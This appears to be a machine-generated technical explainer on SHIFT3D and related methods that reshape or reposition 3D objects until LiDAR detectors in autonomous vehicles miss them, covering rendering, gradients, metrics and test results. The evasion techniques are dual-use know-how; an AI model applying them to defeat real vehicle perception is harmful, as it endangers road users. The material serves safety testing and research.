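# Adversarial 3D objects for testing autonomous-vehicle perception, and whether retraining on them closes safety gaps

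## How a self-driving car detects objects, and what counts as a safety gap

Adversarial 3D objects are computer-generated vehicles, pedestrians and other road objects whose shape or position researchers have altered until a self-driving car's detection software fails to find them. Researchers insert these objects into recorded sensor data or a driving simulator to learn where the software is weak. A leading example is the method described in *SHIFT3D* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from the robotaxi company Cruise. Researchers can also retrain the software on these objects, hoping it will make fewer mistakes on the road. A higher test score after retraining does not necessarily mean the car is safer, and judging whether it is requires knowing what the software does and how researchers score it.

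### From laser pulses to boxes

A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and measures the light that surfaces reflect back. For each pulse it records the distance *r* to the surface, the beam's horizontal angle *α* (azimuth) and its vertical angle *φ* (inclination). The raw result, as Mao, Shi and colleagues explain in *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022), is a range image, a grid with one row per beam and one column per measurement in the sweep. Trigonometry turns each cell of the grid into a point in space:

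x = r cos φ cos α,  y = r cos φ sin α,  z = r sin φ

Together, these points form the point cloud. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings with an average of about 177,000 points per frame. The points are spread very unevenly. A nearby car returns many closely spaced points from the sides that face the sensor, a distant car returns only a few, and the far side of either returns none.

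A 3D object detector is a model that turns this data into boxes. Each box has centre coordinates, a length, width and height, a heading angle and a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". PointPillars, a detector common in this literature, divides the scene into vertical columns, condenses the points in each column into a short list of features, and proposes boxes from the resulting top-down map. Each box also gets a detection score from 0 to 1, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold the developers choose. The model learns to do this from recordings in which people have drawn the correct boxes. Sun and colleagues' dataset contains about 6.1 million labelled vehicle boxes and 2.8 million pedestrian boxes, but only 67,000 cyclist boxes.

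In the textbook design, a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into moving objects, a prediction module estimates where each object will go, and a planner chooses the car's path. If the detector never draws a box around a vehicle, the tracker can't create a track for it, and the planner receives no object to brake for. A tracker can usually fill in a single missed frame. At ten frames per second, a common rate, a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres between frames, but it travels 30 metres during two seconds of continuous misses.

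Commercial cars differ from the textbook design in both sensors and software. Waymo (2026) says its current robotaxis combine LiDAR with cameras and radar, so another sensor may still pick up an object that defeats a LiDAR detector. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla relies on cameras alone, so a LiDAR experiment has no direct bearing on its cars. Some systems also do not keep detection as a separate step. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of its model fuses the sensor data and outputs objects along with richer internal features, a second part predicts other road users and generates paths, and a separate layer checks those paths. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks that go from raw sensor data straight to steering commands. Waymo, a competitor,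 told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety standard. A low detection score on a research detector is therefore evidence about only one component, and that component is simpler than the ones now in commercial service.

### How researchers score a detector

Researchers use different rules for when a detector's predicted box counts as a hit, so an object that counts as detected in one paper can be a miss in another. The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total volume they cover. If the predicted box for a car 4.5 metres long is exactly the right size but sits half a metre too far forward, the boxes share 4 metres of length and together cover 5, so the IoU is 0.8. An error of one metre lowers it to 3.5/5.5, or 0.64, which is a miss under the threshold of 0.7 that Sun and colleagues set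 for vehicles (for pedestrians it is 0.5). *Rethinking Backbone Design for Lightweight 3D Object Detection in LiDAR* (2025) uses the same thresholds for cars and pedestrians on the older KITTI benchmark. The nuScenes benchmark instead matches boxes by the distance between their centres, with thresholds from 0.5 to 4 metres. Chen and colleagues were more lenient with their generated cars and accepted any box whose centre lay within 5 metres.

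Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds at a given score threshold. Suppose a scene holds ten cars. The best matching boxes for nine of them score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The tenth car has no matching box, so its score is 0. The detector also proposes two boxes where there is no car, with scores of 0.65 and 0.3.

| Score threshold | Cars found | Recall | False boxes | Precision |
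|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 1 | 7/8 = 0.88 |

Precision is the share of the boxes that are correct. Lowering the threshold finds more cars and lets in more false boxes, and average precision (AP) condenses that trade-off into one number. For every level of recall *r*, it takes the best precision *p* that the detector achieves at that recall or higher, and averages the results:

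AP = ∫₀¹ max{ p(r′) : r′ ≥ r } dr

For the ten cars this comes to about 0.86.

Chen and colleagues used a simpler measure for objects they inserted themselves, where false boxes were not a concern. They varied the threshold from 0 to 1, plotted recall against it, and measured the area under the curve, called the threshold-recall AUC. A car with a score of 0.9 counts as found at every threshold up to 0.9 and at none above, so the area equals the mean of the ten scores, here 0.62. A lower AUC means the objects are harder to detect.

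A drop in AUC shows that objects have become harder to detect, but the number of objects a vehicle misses depends on its detection threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and an attack lowers the scores of ten cars from 0.9 to 0.6, the AUC falls by 0.3, but the vehicle still detects all ten. If the attack instead lowers their scores from 0.55 to 0.45, the AUC falls by only 0.1, but the vehicle misses all ten.

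Mao and colleagues point out that average precision may also penalize missing a nearby car about as much as missing a distant one, although the first is far more dangerous. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposed weighing each detection error by how much it changes the path that a planner would choose. The drawback, according to Mao and colleagues, is that the planner makes errors of its own. In simulated driving, however, *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that AP-type scores correlated strongly with how well the car drove, and more strongly than planner-based scores did. That study used only one planner and a fairly crude driving score. It also does not show what happens when retraining improves detection of a few unusual objects but hardly changes the average, which is the case of interest here.

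### Rare shapes

A model performs best on the kinds of examples most common in its training data. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, measured this effect among vehicles in the Waymo Open Dataset, about 96% of which are between 3 and 7 metres long. A detector with access to all the human labels reached an average precision (AP) of 0.900 on these vehicles but only 0.602 on those longer than 7 metres. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *FOMO-3D*, mention a similar shortage of construction workers, who seldom appear in ordinary traffic. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VERIA*, add that rare classes vary widely in form, so the few available samples capture little of the variation. Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2021), in *3D-VField*, showed that a standard detector missed crumpled and unusual cars in simulated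 scenes because the geometry of their points differed from what it had learned.

Developers usually wait for their fleet to encounter an unusual object, then collect and label the data and retrain the detector. Waymo describes a version in which software flags poor driving in its logs, generates better behaviour as training data and tests the result in simulation before release. Jiang and colleagues made collection more efficient with a model that estimates how rare each object is in the training data. Long vehicles made up 2.6% of a random selection but nearly 32% of the selection made by their best method. This approach still requires someone to encounter the object first. Chen and colleagues argue that an algorithm should search for shapes that would defeat the detector, before any car encounters them.

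Jiang and colleagues' results complicate that proposal. They distinguish *rare* objects, which a detector misses for lack of examples, from *hard* ones, which are inherently ambiguous, such as a car that is almost wholly hidden. More data helps mainly with rare objects. When they selected training examples only by how badly the detector had done on them, the selection favoured hard objects and did not improve the detector. An algorithm that searches only for low scores could fail in the same way. Chen and colleagues require at least 300 LiDAR points on each inserted object, which rules out nearly invisible cars but not every other kind of ambiguity.

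### Hidden perturbations and visible shapes

The idea of searching for failures comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong. In the classic case, the alteration is a faint pattern across the pixels of a photograph, too small for a person to notice. Such patterns are a security concern because an attacker has to add them, but an engineer learns little from them about which real cars a model will get wrong. A generated hard object differs visibly from the original but still looks like a car or a person. A car of that shape could conceivably be on the road, although the search doesn't guarantee that anyone has built one. Some alterations fall between these two kinds. For example, Lehner and colleagues shift LiDAR points by up to 30 centimetres along the sensor's line of sight, which changes a car's surface but keeps its overall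 form.

Searches also differ in how much access to the detector they need. A white-box search uses the detector's internals to compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small change of shape lowers the score fastest. Chen and colleagues use a white-box search. A black-box search uses only the detector's outputs, so it tries variants and keeps those that score lower. An outside attacker may not have white-box access, but a company testing its own detector normally does.

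### Replay and reaction

Scoring a detector on recordings is open-loop testing, because the recording plays on regardless of what the software does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares open-loop replay to stepping into a video in which the other traffic does not react to you. In a closed-loop simulation, the car's actions change what happens next. If it brakes late, the gap to the vehicle ahead shrinks and the next sensor frame looks different.

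A change can improve a system's open-loop score and still make its closed-loop driving worse. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, retrained a planner on driving from a new vehicle and then optimised it for an open-loop score, which rose from 0.698 to 0.809. In closed loop, over 90 short traffic events, its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its rate of at-fault collisions rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. They traced the failure to the planner starting each plan about 0.7 metres per second too fast. This error barely affected the open-loop score, but in closed loop the car replanned about every half second and added the error again each time. The same method improved closed-loop driving on a public benchmark, so the reversal does not always happen. The study tested a planner, so whether detectors behave similarly needs a separate test.

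### Four claims about retraining

A safety gap is a type of real driving situation in which a software failure makes a collision more likely. The claim that retraining on generated hard objects "closes the safety gap" can mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest.

1. *The detector finds the generated objects it was trained on.* A retest on those same objects is enough to show this.
2. *The detector withstands a fresh attack.* Researchers have to run the search again, this time against the retrained model, and see whether it still turns up objects that the model misses.
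3. *The detector finds real rare objects better.* This takes recordings of real vehicles and people that had no part in the generation, and a check that the detector has not become worse on ordinary traffic.
4. *The car has fewer near misses and crashes.* The evidence has to come from closed-loop driving or from the road, with an outcome such as time to collision (the seconds left before contact if nobody changes speed or course) or a count of actual crashes.

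Each claim needs its own evidence. A detector can memorize a batch of odd cars and still miss the ones the next search finds. It can resist every search within one family of shapes, such as saloons and estate cars, and be no better at detecting a flatbed trailer. It can also detect more real trailers without any change in the number of crashes, if radar was already detecting them or if the ones it used to miss were too far away to matter. Some tests fall between two claims. Lehner and colleagues trained on deformed cars and tested on a separate set of damaged and rare ones, which is stronger evidence than a retest on the training objects, but the damaged cars came from a simulator.

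Proving the strongest claim would not prove the weaker ones, because a fleet can crash less for reasons unrelated to its detector. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports 82% to 92% fewer crashes than an average human driver in three severity categories, over more than 170 million miles without a human driver. These figures come from the company itself and measure the right kind of outcome, but they compare a whole system with human drivers. Crediting retraining with any of the difference would require comparing the same car with and without the retrained detector.

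## How gradients reshape or move an object until a detector misses it

SHIFT3D, a white-box search by Chen and colleagues, describes a car with 256 numbers, draws it into a recorded LiDAR scene and runs the detector. It then traces the detection score back through the calculation to find which way to nudge each number to lower it. It adjusts the numbers and repeats the cycle, 40 times in all. A second version keeps the shape fixed and moves and turns the car instead.

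### A car as 256 numbers

SHIFT3D stores its cars in a type of neural network that *DeepSDF* (Park, Florence and colleagues, 2019) introduced. The network represents a shape by its signed distance function (SDF), which gives the distance from any point in space to the object's nearest surface, with a minus sign for points inside the object. A point 30 cm outside a car door has the value 0.3, and a point 5 cm inside it has −0.05. The surface is the set of points where the value is zero.

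The network, written g(z, x), takes a point x and a list of numbers z, the latent code, and returns the signed distance. Changing z changes the car. For training, Park and colleagues took a library of shapes, sampled points x_j around each shape i, computed the true distances s_j, and minimised

Σ_i [ Σ_j | clamp(g(z_i, x_j), δ) − clamp(s_j, δ) | + ‖z_i‖² / σ² ]

over the network's weights and all the codes z_i at once. The clamp cuts off every distance beyond ±δ, so the network spends its capacity on the region near the surface. The last term pulls the codes towards zero, which keeps them close together. To find the code of a new shape, one freezes the network and searches for the z that fits best.

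A 7.4-megabyte network represents thousands of chairs, while a single uncompressed 3D bitmap with 512 cells per side takes 16.8 megabytes. More important for SHIFT3D, codes between those of two training shapes decode to plausible intermediate shapes, so a search can pass through codes that match no car in the library and still produce something with a bonnet, a cabin and wheels.

Chen and colleagues trained their version on the cars in ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models. They chose five starting cars (a coupe, a sports car, an SUV, a convertible and a beach wagon) and scaled each by hand to a realistic size.

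### Drawing the car into a recording

A recording contains only the points where the laser beams originally landed, so the program has to work out where they would have landed with the new car in the way. It reconstructs each beam by drawing a straight line from the sensor to the recorded point, then checks whether the line enters the car.

In *Supplementary Material for SHIFT3D*, Chen, Chen and colleagues describe how they find where each beam hits the inserted car. They skip any beam that stays outside a 7-metre sphere around the car. Along each remaining beam, they evaluate g at points no more than 10 cm apart, starting from the sensor. If every value is positive, the beam misses the car and its recorded point does not move. Otherwise, the first negative value shows that the beam has entered the car within the last 10 cm. A binary search then halves that interval 30 times to find a point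 where g is within 10⁻⁶ of zero, and the program moves the recorded point there.

This handles occlusion in both directions. Beams that would have hit the road behind the car return points from its bodywork instead, and beams that hit a real pole in front of the car stop there, so the pole hides part of the car.

The method makes two simplifications that affect how real the car looks to a detector. First, it adds no new beams to the recording. Suppose the sensor is 2 metres above the road and a beam would hit the roof of a car 30 metres away at a height of 1.5 metres. Without the car, that beam would reach the road 120 metres out. If the sensor received no return from that far away, the recording doesn't include the beam, and that part of the roof gets no points. Second, Chen and colleagues assume that every beam that hits the car returns to the sensor. Real sensors lose some returns, depending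 on the material and the angle.

Newer LiDAR simulators model those losses. *LiDAR-GS* (2024) builds a scene out of Gaussian splats, which are small soft-edged blobs, and learns the probability that a beam hitting each one returns nothing. *URL-Sim* (2026) also fits such a probability, then trains a second network to refine the pattern of missing points. Both systems reconstruct recorded scenes, but their renderers are differentiable, so a search for hard-to-detect objects could in principle run through them.

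### What the search lowers

A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for one car. If a search suppresses only the best box, the next best can take its place. SHIFT3D therefore lowers the scores of all of them, using the loss

L_adv = Σ_j −IoU(y*, y_j) · log(1 − p_j)

where y* is the car's true box, y_j a proposed box and p_j its detection score. A box with an IoU of 0.8 and a score of 0.9 adds 1.84 to the loss. If its score falls to 0.5 it adds 0.55, and at 0.05 only 0.04. A box that does not overlap the car at all adds nothing. The program treats the IoU as a fixed weight and sends gradients back only through the scores, so the search tries to make the car disappear rather than to shift its box.

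The loss comes from *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), in which Tu, Ren and colleagues at Uber's self-driving unit designed objects that hide a car when placed on its roof. The loss counts only boxes whose score and IoU are both above 0.1.

Nothing in this loss keeps the object looking like a car, so Chen and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the starting code z₀:

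L = L_adv + λ ‖z − z₀‖²

They chose λ = 10 for the coupe and the sports car and λ = 1 for the other three. According to the paper, a length of 0.01 is about 5% of the average distance between the starting code and the final one, so that average is near 0.2. At that distance, the penalty is 0.04 with λ = 1 and 0.4 with λ = 10. A single confident box adds a loss of 1.84, so the penalty is relatively small at first, but it matters more as the scores approach zero.

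Pose has hard limits instead of a penalty. The program may move the car up to 4 metres across the ground, tilt it by up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), and turn it to any heading. If an update breaks a limit, the program projects the pose back to the nearest permitted one. The true box has to move with the car at every step, because otherwise the search could lower the loss by moving the car out of the box.

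Two more checks test physical plausibility. No recorded point may lie more than 0.02 inside the car, which rules out a car that overlaps a wall or a tree. The car must also touch the ground. The published form of this second condition seems to contain a misprint, because it requires at least one scene point with an SDF value *greater* than 0.02, and almost any distant point satisfies that. It was probably meant to require at least one point *within* 0.02 of the surface.

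After each step, the program redraws the car, computes the loss, and saves the result only if it passes these checks and has the lowest loss so far. The checks do not affect the direction of the steps. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out traffic rules, so a car may end up sideways across a lane. In one of their examples, the detection score fell from 0.82 through 0.60, 0.43 and 0.35 to 0.03 as the shape changed.

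### From the score back to the shape

The detector is a neural network, so standard software can compute how the loss changes when a LiDAR point moves. The shape network is also differentiable. The binary search between them has no useful derivative. SHIFT3D avoids differentiating the search by using the fact that the returned point lies on the surface.

Let s be the sensor's position, e the direction of a beam (a vector of length 1) and k the distance to the car along it. The point is x = s + k e, and because it lies on the surface,

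g(z, s + k e) = 0

Now change one of the 256 numbers, z_j, by a tiny amount. The surface moves, and k has to change so that g stays at zero. Differentiating both sides gives

∂g/∂z_j + (e · ∂g/∂x) · dk/dz_j = 0

and therefore

dk/dz_j = −(∂g/∂z_j) / (e · ∂g/∂x)

The numerator is the change in the signed distance at that point when the code changes. The denominator is the change in the signed distance for each metre travelled along the beam. The point itself can only slide along its beam, so the effect on the loss is

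dL/dz_j = Σ_i m_i · (e_i · dL/dx_i) · dk_i/dz_j

where m_i is 1 for points on the inserted car and 0 for all others. The formula for pose has the same denominator.

In practice this takes three backward passes. The first runs through the detector and gives dL/dx for every point. The second runs through the shape network and gives the denominators. The program then holds both sets of numbers constant, uses them to weight the SDF values, and runs a third pass to get the gradient for z. Niemeyer, Mescheder and colleagues (2019) had already derived the formula in *Differentiable Volumetric Rendering* to learn 3D shapes from photographs. They noted that it saves memory because the software doesn't have to store the steps of the search along each ray.

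A sphere makes a good test case, because its shape has only one number, the radius r. Put a sphere with a radius of 1 metre 20 metres from the sensor. Its signed distance function is g = |x − c| − r, where c is the centre. Then ∂g/∂r = −1, and ∂g/∂x is the unit vector n that points straight out of the surface, so

dk/dr = 1 / (e · n)

A beam aimed at the centre travels 19 metres and meets the surface head-on. There e · n = −1 and dk/dr = −1, so if the sphere's radius grows by 1 cm, the beam gets 1 cm shorter. A beam that would pass 0.8 metres from the centre travels 19.38 metres and meets the surface at a slant. There e · n = −√(1 − 0.8²) = −0.6 and dk/dr = −1.67, so the same growth shortens the beam by 1.67 cm.

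Sliding the sphere works the same way. If the sphere moves 1 cm sideways, the head-on beam does not change length to first order. The slanted beam gets 1.33 cm longer if the sphere moves away from it and shorter by the same amount if the sphere moves towards it.

### What goes wrong at the outline

As a beam passes closer to the edge of the sphere, e · n shrinks and the gradient grows. Just past the edge, the beam misses the sphere, so m_i and the gradient are both zero. The table compares the change the formula gives with the true change when the sphere grows by 1 cm. A wall 40 metres away returns the beams that miss the sphere.

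| Beam's distance from the centre | Beam length | dk/dr | Change by the formula | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 19.00 m | −1.00 | −1.0 cm | −1.0 cm |
| 0.8 m | 19.38 m | −1.67 | −1.7 cm | −1.7 cm |
| 0.99 m | 19.83 m | −7.09 | −7.1 cm | −5.9 cm |
| 1.005 m | 40.00 m (wall) | 0 | 0 | −20.1 m |

The last row shows the serious case. The slightly larger sphere blocks a beam that used to hit the wall, so the beam's point jumps 20 metres towards the sensor. The formula doesn't capture this jump because it only describes how points already on the object move along their beams.

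The following implications for SHIFT3D are inferred from the algebra, and Chen and colleagues do not report them. If 300 beams are spread evenly over the face of the sphere, growing the sphere by 1 cm moves the existing points by 2 cm on average and adds about six new points near the edge. The gradient includes the movement but not the new points. The new points may matter more, because a 2 cm shift hardly affects a detector, but its output may change when a part of the scene gains or loses all its points. One way to hide a car is to reduce the number of beams that hit it, but the gradient cannot directly guide the shape toward that. The program does redraw the car after every step, so it accounts for new and lost points afterwards and can keep a shape if those changes happened to help hide the car. A smaller concern is that the very large gradients just inside the edge could let a few grazing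 beams dominate an update, since the published algorithm has no step that caps them.

Computer graphics has the same problem, since the colour of a pixel jumps when an object's outline crosses it. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Approach to Differentiable Rendering of SDFs*, write the derivative of a rendered image as a sum of two terms:

dI/dθ = ∫ ∂f/∂θ dσ + ∫_B v · Δf dτ

The first term covers smooth changes inside each region. The second term, taken along the visible outline B, multiplies the outline's speed v by the jump in brightness Δf across it. SHIFT3D's gradient corresponds to only the first term.

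Outlines are difficult to sample because they have no width. A ray touches one exactly when the smallest SDF value along it is zero. Wang and colleagues instead accept every ray whose smallest SDF value lies between 0 and a small ε, which turns the outline into a thin band. With ε = 1 cm, the beam that passes the sphere at 1.005 metres falls inside the band because it comes within half a centimetre of the surface. This method slightly biases the gradient. *Differentiable Rendering of Neural SDFs through Reparameterization* (2022) avoids the bias by warping the set of rays to follow the moving edge, but according to Wang and colleagues such methods usually make the gradient much noisier. *Differentiable Surface Rendering via Non-Differentiable Sampling* (2021) comes closest to the way SHIFT3D divides the work. It finds the surface points with a gradient-free search, then spreads each one softly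 over its neighbours so that edges also have a derivative.

Adapting these remedies to LiDAR would take some work. A pixel adds up light from many rays, so the jump on one ray is just one term in the sum, but a detector's score isn't a sum over beams. To find how much one extra point changes the score, the program would have to run the detector with and without that point, or approximate the difference.

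Another approach adds a separate loss for rays that miss the object. *DIST* (2019) uses the smallest SDF value along each ray to draw a soft outline, so a near miss still produces a gradient. Niemeyer and colleagues penalise rays that hit the model where the photograph shows background, and rays that miss it where the photograph shows the object. Both methods need an image of the correct outline, which isn't available when searching for objects the detector misses, because nobody knows in advance which outline will fool it.

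Another option is the shape model in *A Deep Signed Directional Distance Function for Object Shape Representation* (Zobeidi and Atanasov, 2021), a network that takes a position and a viewing direction and returns the distance to the surface in that direction. A LiDAR sensor measures the same distance, so rendering a car would need no search along the beam. A miss counts as an infinite distance. *Differentiable Rendering* (2020), a survey, gives infinite background distances as the reason some earlier methods could not produce differentiable outlines. Zobeidi and Atanasov squash all distances into a finite range so that a network can learn hits and misses together. But training needs distance measurements from many directions, and they had to synthesise extra views to get enough.

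### Gradients that stop inside the detector

The gradient can also be lost in the detector's own processing. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) attacked Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo sorted LiDAR points into a grid and gave its network figures such as the number of points in each cell and their greatest height. If a point moves by a millimetre and stays in its cell, the count does not change, so its gradient is zero. Cao and colleagues replaced the count with a soft version in which each point contributes fractions to the eight nearest cell centres, and these fractions change smoothly as the point moves. The soft count differed slightly from the real one, however, and objects that fooled the network with the soft count did not always fool it with the real one. Cao and colleagues then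 sharpened the soft count to bring it closer to the real one.

PointPillars, the main detector in the SHIFT3D experiments, also sorts points into columns, but it feeds the points' coordinates to a neural network. A gradient therefore exists when a point moves within a column, but not when it crosses into the next one.

Because the detector PIXOR records only whether each cell is occupied, Tu and colleagues searched for adversarial shapes without gradients. Their genetic algorithm keeps a population of 16 candidate shapes and scores each one over 100 queries, so one generation takes about 1,600 detector runs. It keeps the best candidates and creates the rest by combining pairs of good ones and adding random noise. On a variant of PIXOR that allowed both kinds of search, the genetic algorithm and the gradient method hid cars about equally well. Gradients are therefore convenient but not necessary,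 at least when the shape is described by a few hundred numbers and enough queries are available. Tu and colleagues also looked for a single object that works in every scene, whereas SHIFT3D makes a new shape for each scene.

### Other things to optimise

A search can adjust several things, including the latent code of a shape network. What it adjusts determines which objects it can find, and therefore what a developer can learn from them.

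| What the search changes | What keeps the object recognisable | Main cost | Gradient to the LiDAR points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh vertices | Limits on movement, smoothness penalty | No built-in idea of a car | Yes, except at outlines |
| Principal components of SDF grids | A library of known shapes | Coarse detail, little variety | Yes, except at outlines |
| Latent code of a shape network | Training on cars, distance penalty | Some codes decode to odd hybrids | Yes, except at outlines |
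| Deformation field on recorded points | Small maximum shift | Cannot change which beams hit | Yes, points move directly |
| Radiance field or Gaussian splats | Resemblance to recorded data | No sharp surface | Yes, outlines included |
| Text prompt for a 3D generator | The generator's training | Only coarse control | By way of scores for each word |

A mesh is a net of triangles, and the search moves its corners. Tu and colleagues started from a ball with 162 corners, or 486 coordinates, inside a box roughly the size of a large suitcase. They preferred meshes because software can compute exactly where a beam crosses a triangle, whereas an SDF requires a numerical search. To keep the surface smooth, they penalised the distance between each corner and the average position of its neighbours. Meshes can also carry colour, so *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021)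 rendered one object as both a camera image and LiDAR points to attack a detector that combines the two. SHIFT3D's cars have a shape but no colour, so they can test only LiDAR.

In another experiment, Tu and colleagues started with models of a couch, a canoe and other things people tie to a car roof, and moved no vertex by more than 3 cm. A separate classifier still recognised the altered couch with 93.8% confidence and the canoe with 99.9%. Chen and colleagues object that earlier mesh attacks produced either meaningless lumps or changes too small to see. This is fair to the suitcase-sized objects, which resemble nothing in particular, but less fair to the roof objects, which are ordinary things a car might carry. The 3 cm limit did prevent the search from turning one kind of couch into another, and SHIFT3D's latent code allows larger changes of that sort.

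**Principal component analysis** can describe a car with very few numbers. It takes a library of cars stored as 3D grids of SDF values, computes the average grid, and finds the few directions in which the grids differ most. A new car is the average plus a weighted sum of those directions. The search adjusts the weights, and ten weights are few enough to search without gradients. But blending grids blurs the shapes. *Mending Neural Implicit Modeling for 3D Vehicle Reconstruction in the Wild* (Duggal, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the results as coarse and mostly limited to saloons and smaller cars. In its tests on LiDAR scans of real vehicles, a method of this type recovered 65.6% of the true shape, compared with 84.7% for DeepSDF. This is a serious limitation when searching for rare vehicles such as flatbed trailers, whose shapes are very different from the average car.

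DeepSDF gives finer detail, but not every latent code of 256 numbers decodes to a car. Duggal and colleagues found that fitting DeepSDF to sparse real scans could produce a hybrid of a van and a truck, and that different starting codes led to different shapes for the same scan. When Chen and colleagues looked for real cars that resembled their generated ones, fitting all 256 numbers to a real scan often gave unrealistic shapes. They therefore restricted the fit to the ten main directions of variation among their training codes.

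The search for hard objects runs in all 256 dimensions, and only the penalty keeps it near the starting car. A short distance between codes doesn't guarantee a realistic shape. However, the search starts from a clean library car and moves only a little, which is easier than fitting a few dozen noisy points. Chen and colleagues also displayed 50 randomly chosen results and judged most of them meaningful, but they did this by eye and not with a separate classifier. Duggal and colleagues offer a stronger safeguard. They train a second network to tell natural shapes from unnatural ones and add its output to the loss, so that its gradient pushes the code back towards realistic cars. The same term could be added to SHIFT3D's loss.

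**Deformation fields.** Lehner and colleagues need no shape model because they move each recorded point of a real car along the beam that recorded it. This also means the software doesn't have to retrace any beams. The result keeps the realism of the original scan, including its missing points. However, the same beams still hit the car, so the search can dent a door but cannot lower the roof or lengthen the body.

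Radiance fields and splats describe a scene as a semi-transparent volume, which a renderer adds up along each ray. The outline problem disappears because nothing in the volume has a hard edge. Wang and colleagues describe this as softening the whole surface, whereas their own method softens only the outline. A developer could build such a model from recordings of a real street, including how the street looks to the cameras. However, a search could lower the detector's score by adding a thin haze that no workshop could build. Before building the object, someone would have to extract a solid surface and check that the detector still misses it.

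**Text prompts.** *OBJVanish* (2025) searches over the verb, object and pose in a prompt about a pedestrian, and a text-to-3D generator produces the geometry. This covers far more kinds of object than a library of cars does. But because the search changes only words, it can replace one pose with another but can't make a fine adjustment such as raising an arm by five degrees.

### Pedestrians and joints

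SHIFT3D covered only vehicles, since its shape network modelled automobiles and its detectors were scored on the Vehicle class. Pedestrians need a different shape model because a person's outline changes with every step, even though their build does not. A single latent code would not distinguish a tall person from one reaching upwards.

Body models keep the two apart. They take one list of numbers for build and another for joint angles, and deform a template mesh accordingly. Tu and colleagues cite the quality of such meshes for faces and bodies as one reason to use meshes at all. Zobeidi and Atanasov mention an SDF counterpart, A-SDF, which has separate codes for shape and articulation. If the mesh depends smoothly on the joint angles, the derivation for cars carries over. When a joint angle φ changes, the surface at a given point moves with some velocity w, and the beam length changes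 by

dk/dφ = (n · w) / (n · e)

Changing one joint angle then moves a whole limb. If an arm is 0.7 metres long from shoulder to hand, turning the shoulder by 0.1 radians moves the hand by 7 cm and the middle of the arm by 3.5 cm, and the arm keeps its length. A search that moves each mesh corner independently would have to coordinate hundreds of corners to do the same, and could just as easily stretch or tear the arm. Developers could also limit each joint to the human range of motion, much as SHIFT3D limits a car's tilt. If the search showed that the detector misses people who are bending down, engineers could respond by collecting recordings of people bending down.

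A body model would also make the outline problem worse. If an arm swings towards the sensor, the beams hitting it get shorter and the gradient reflects the change. If it swings sideways, a beam that hits the middle of the arm head-on has n · w = 0, and the important change is which beams hit the arm. At 20 metres, beams 0.2 degrees apart are 7 cm apart, so only one or two per row hit a forearm 8 cm thick. SHIFT3D's beam tracing would also need finer steps. With test points 10 cm apart along a beam, the forearm could fall between two of them about one time in five, even when the beam passes through its centre, and the program would draw the person without that part of the arm.

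## Tests on recorded driving data: which vehicles and poses detectors miss

Chen and colleagues tested SHIFT3D on 500 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset's validation set, which their detectors had not been trained on. They inserted each of their five cars at a random heading, 15 to 50 metres from the recording vehicle. They set the lower limit partly because closer cars return so many points that the program could run out of memory. The tests therefore leave out distances under 15 metres, where a miss is most urgent. The detectors used only the positions of the points, not how brightly each one reflected.

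The table gives the threshold-recall AUC for PointPillars.

| Car | Original | Random shape | SHIFT3D shape | Random pose | SHIFT3D pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupe | 0.755 | 0.716 | 0.466 | 0.683 | 0.580 |
| Sports car | 0.756 | 0.721 | 0.448 | 0.705 | 0.574 |
| SUV | 0.755 | 0.728 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.571 |
| Convertible | 0.681 | 0.625 | 0.390 | 0.611 | 0.489 |
| Beach wagon | 0.779 | 0.746 | 0.514 | 0.713 | 0.648 |

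Each random shape is as far from the starting code as the shape the search found, and the random poses obey the same limits as the searched ones. Across the five cars, a random change of shape causes an average drop of 0.04, compared with 0.29 for the search. For pose, the average drops are 0.06 and 0.17. PointPillars therefore tolerates most changes of this size but fails on particular ones. The comparison slightly favors the search, which keeps the best of 40 steps, while the random column shows a single draw. Keeping the best of 40 random draws would be fairer. That probably would not close the gap for shape, but it might for pose, where the gap is less than half as wide.

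Shapes close to the generated coupes are detected almost as poorly. When Chen and colleagues added a little noise to the coupes' latent codes, the AUC rose only from 0.466 to 0.469. If they added the noise to each of the 256 numbers in a code separately, as is usual, the noisy codes were about 0.16 from the generated ones, nearly as far as the search had moved the codes. The generated cars also lowered scores in other surroundings. Chen and colleagues put each one into ten scenes at new headings and divided the area around the sensor into 10-metre squares. In every square they tested, the average score was lower than for the original car.

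### Shapes carry over to another detector, poses hardly do

SST, a transformer-based detector, is better than PointPillars on ordinary traffic, with an average precision of 90.0 against 82.3 for vehicles seen from above, but it was about as easy to fool. Chen and colleagues report in their supplement that a search against SST lowered the coupe's AUC from 0.812 to 0.533, and that the average drop over the five cars was 0.27.

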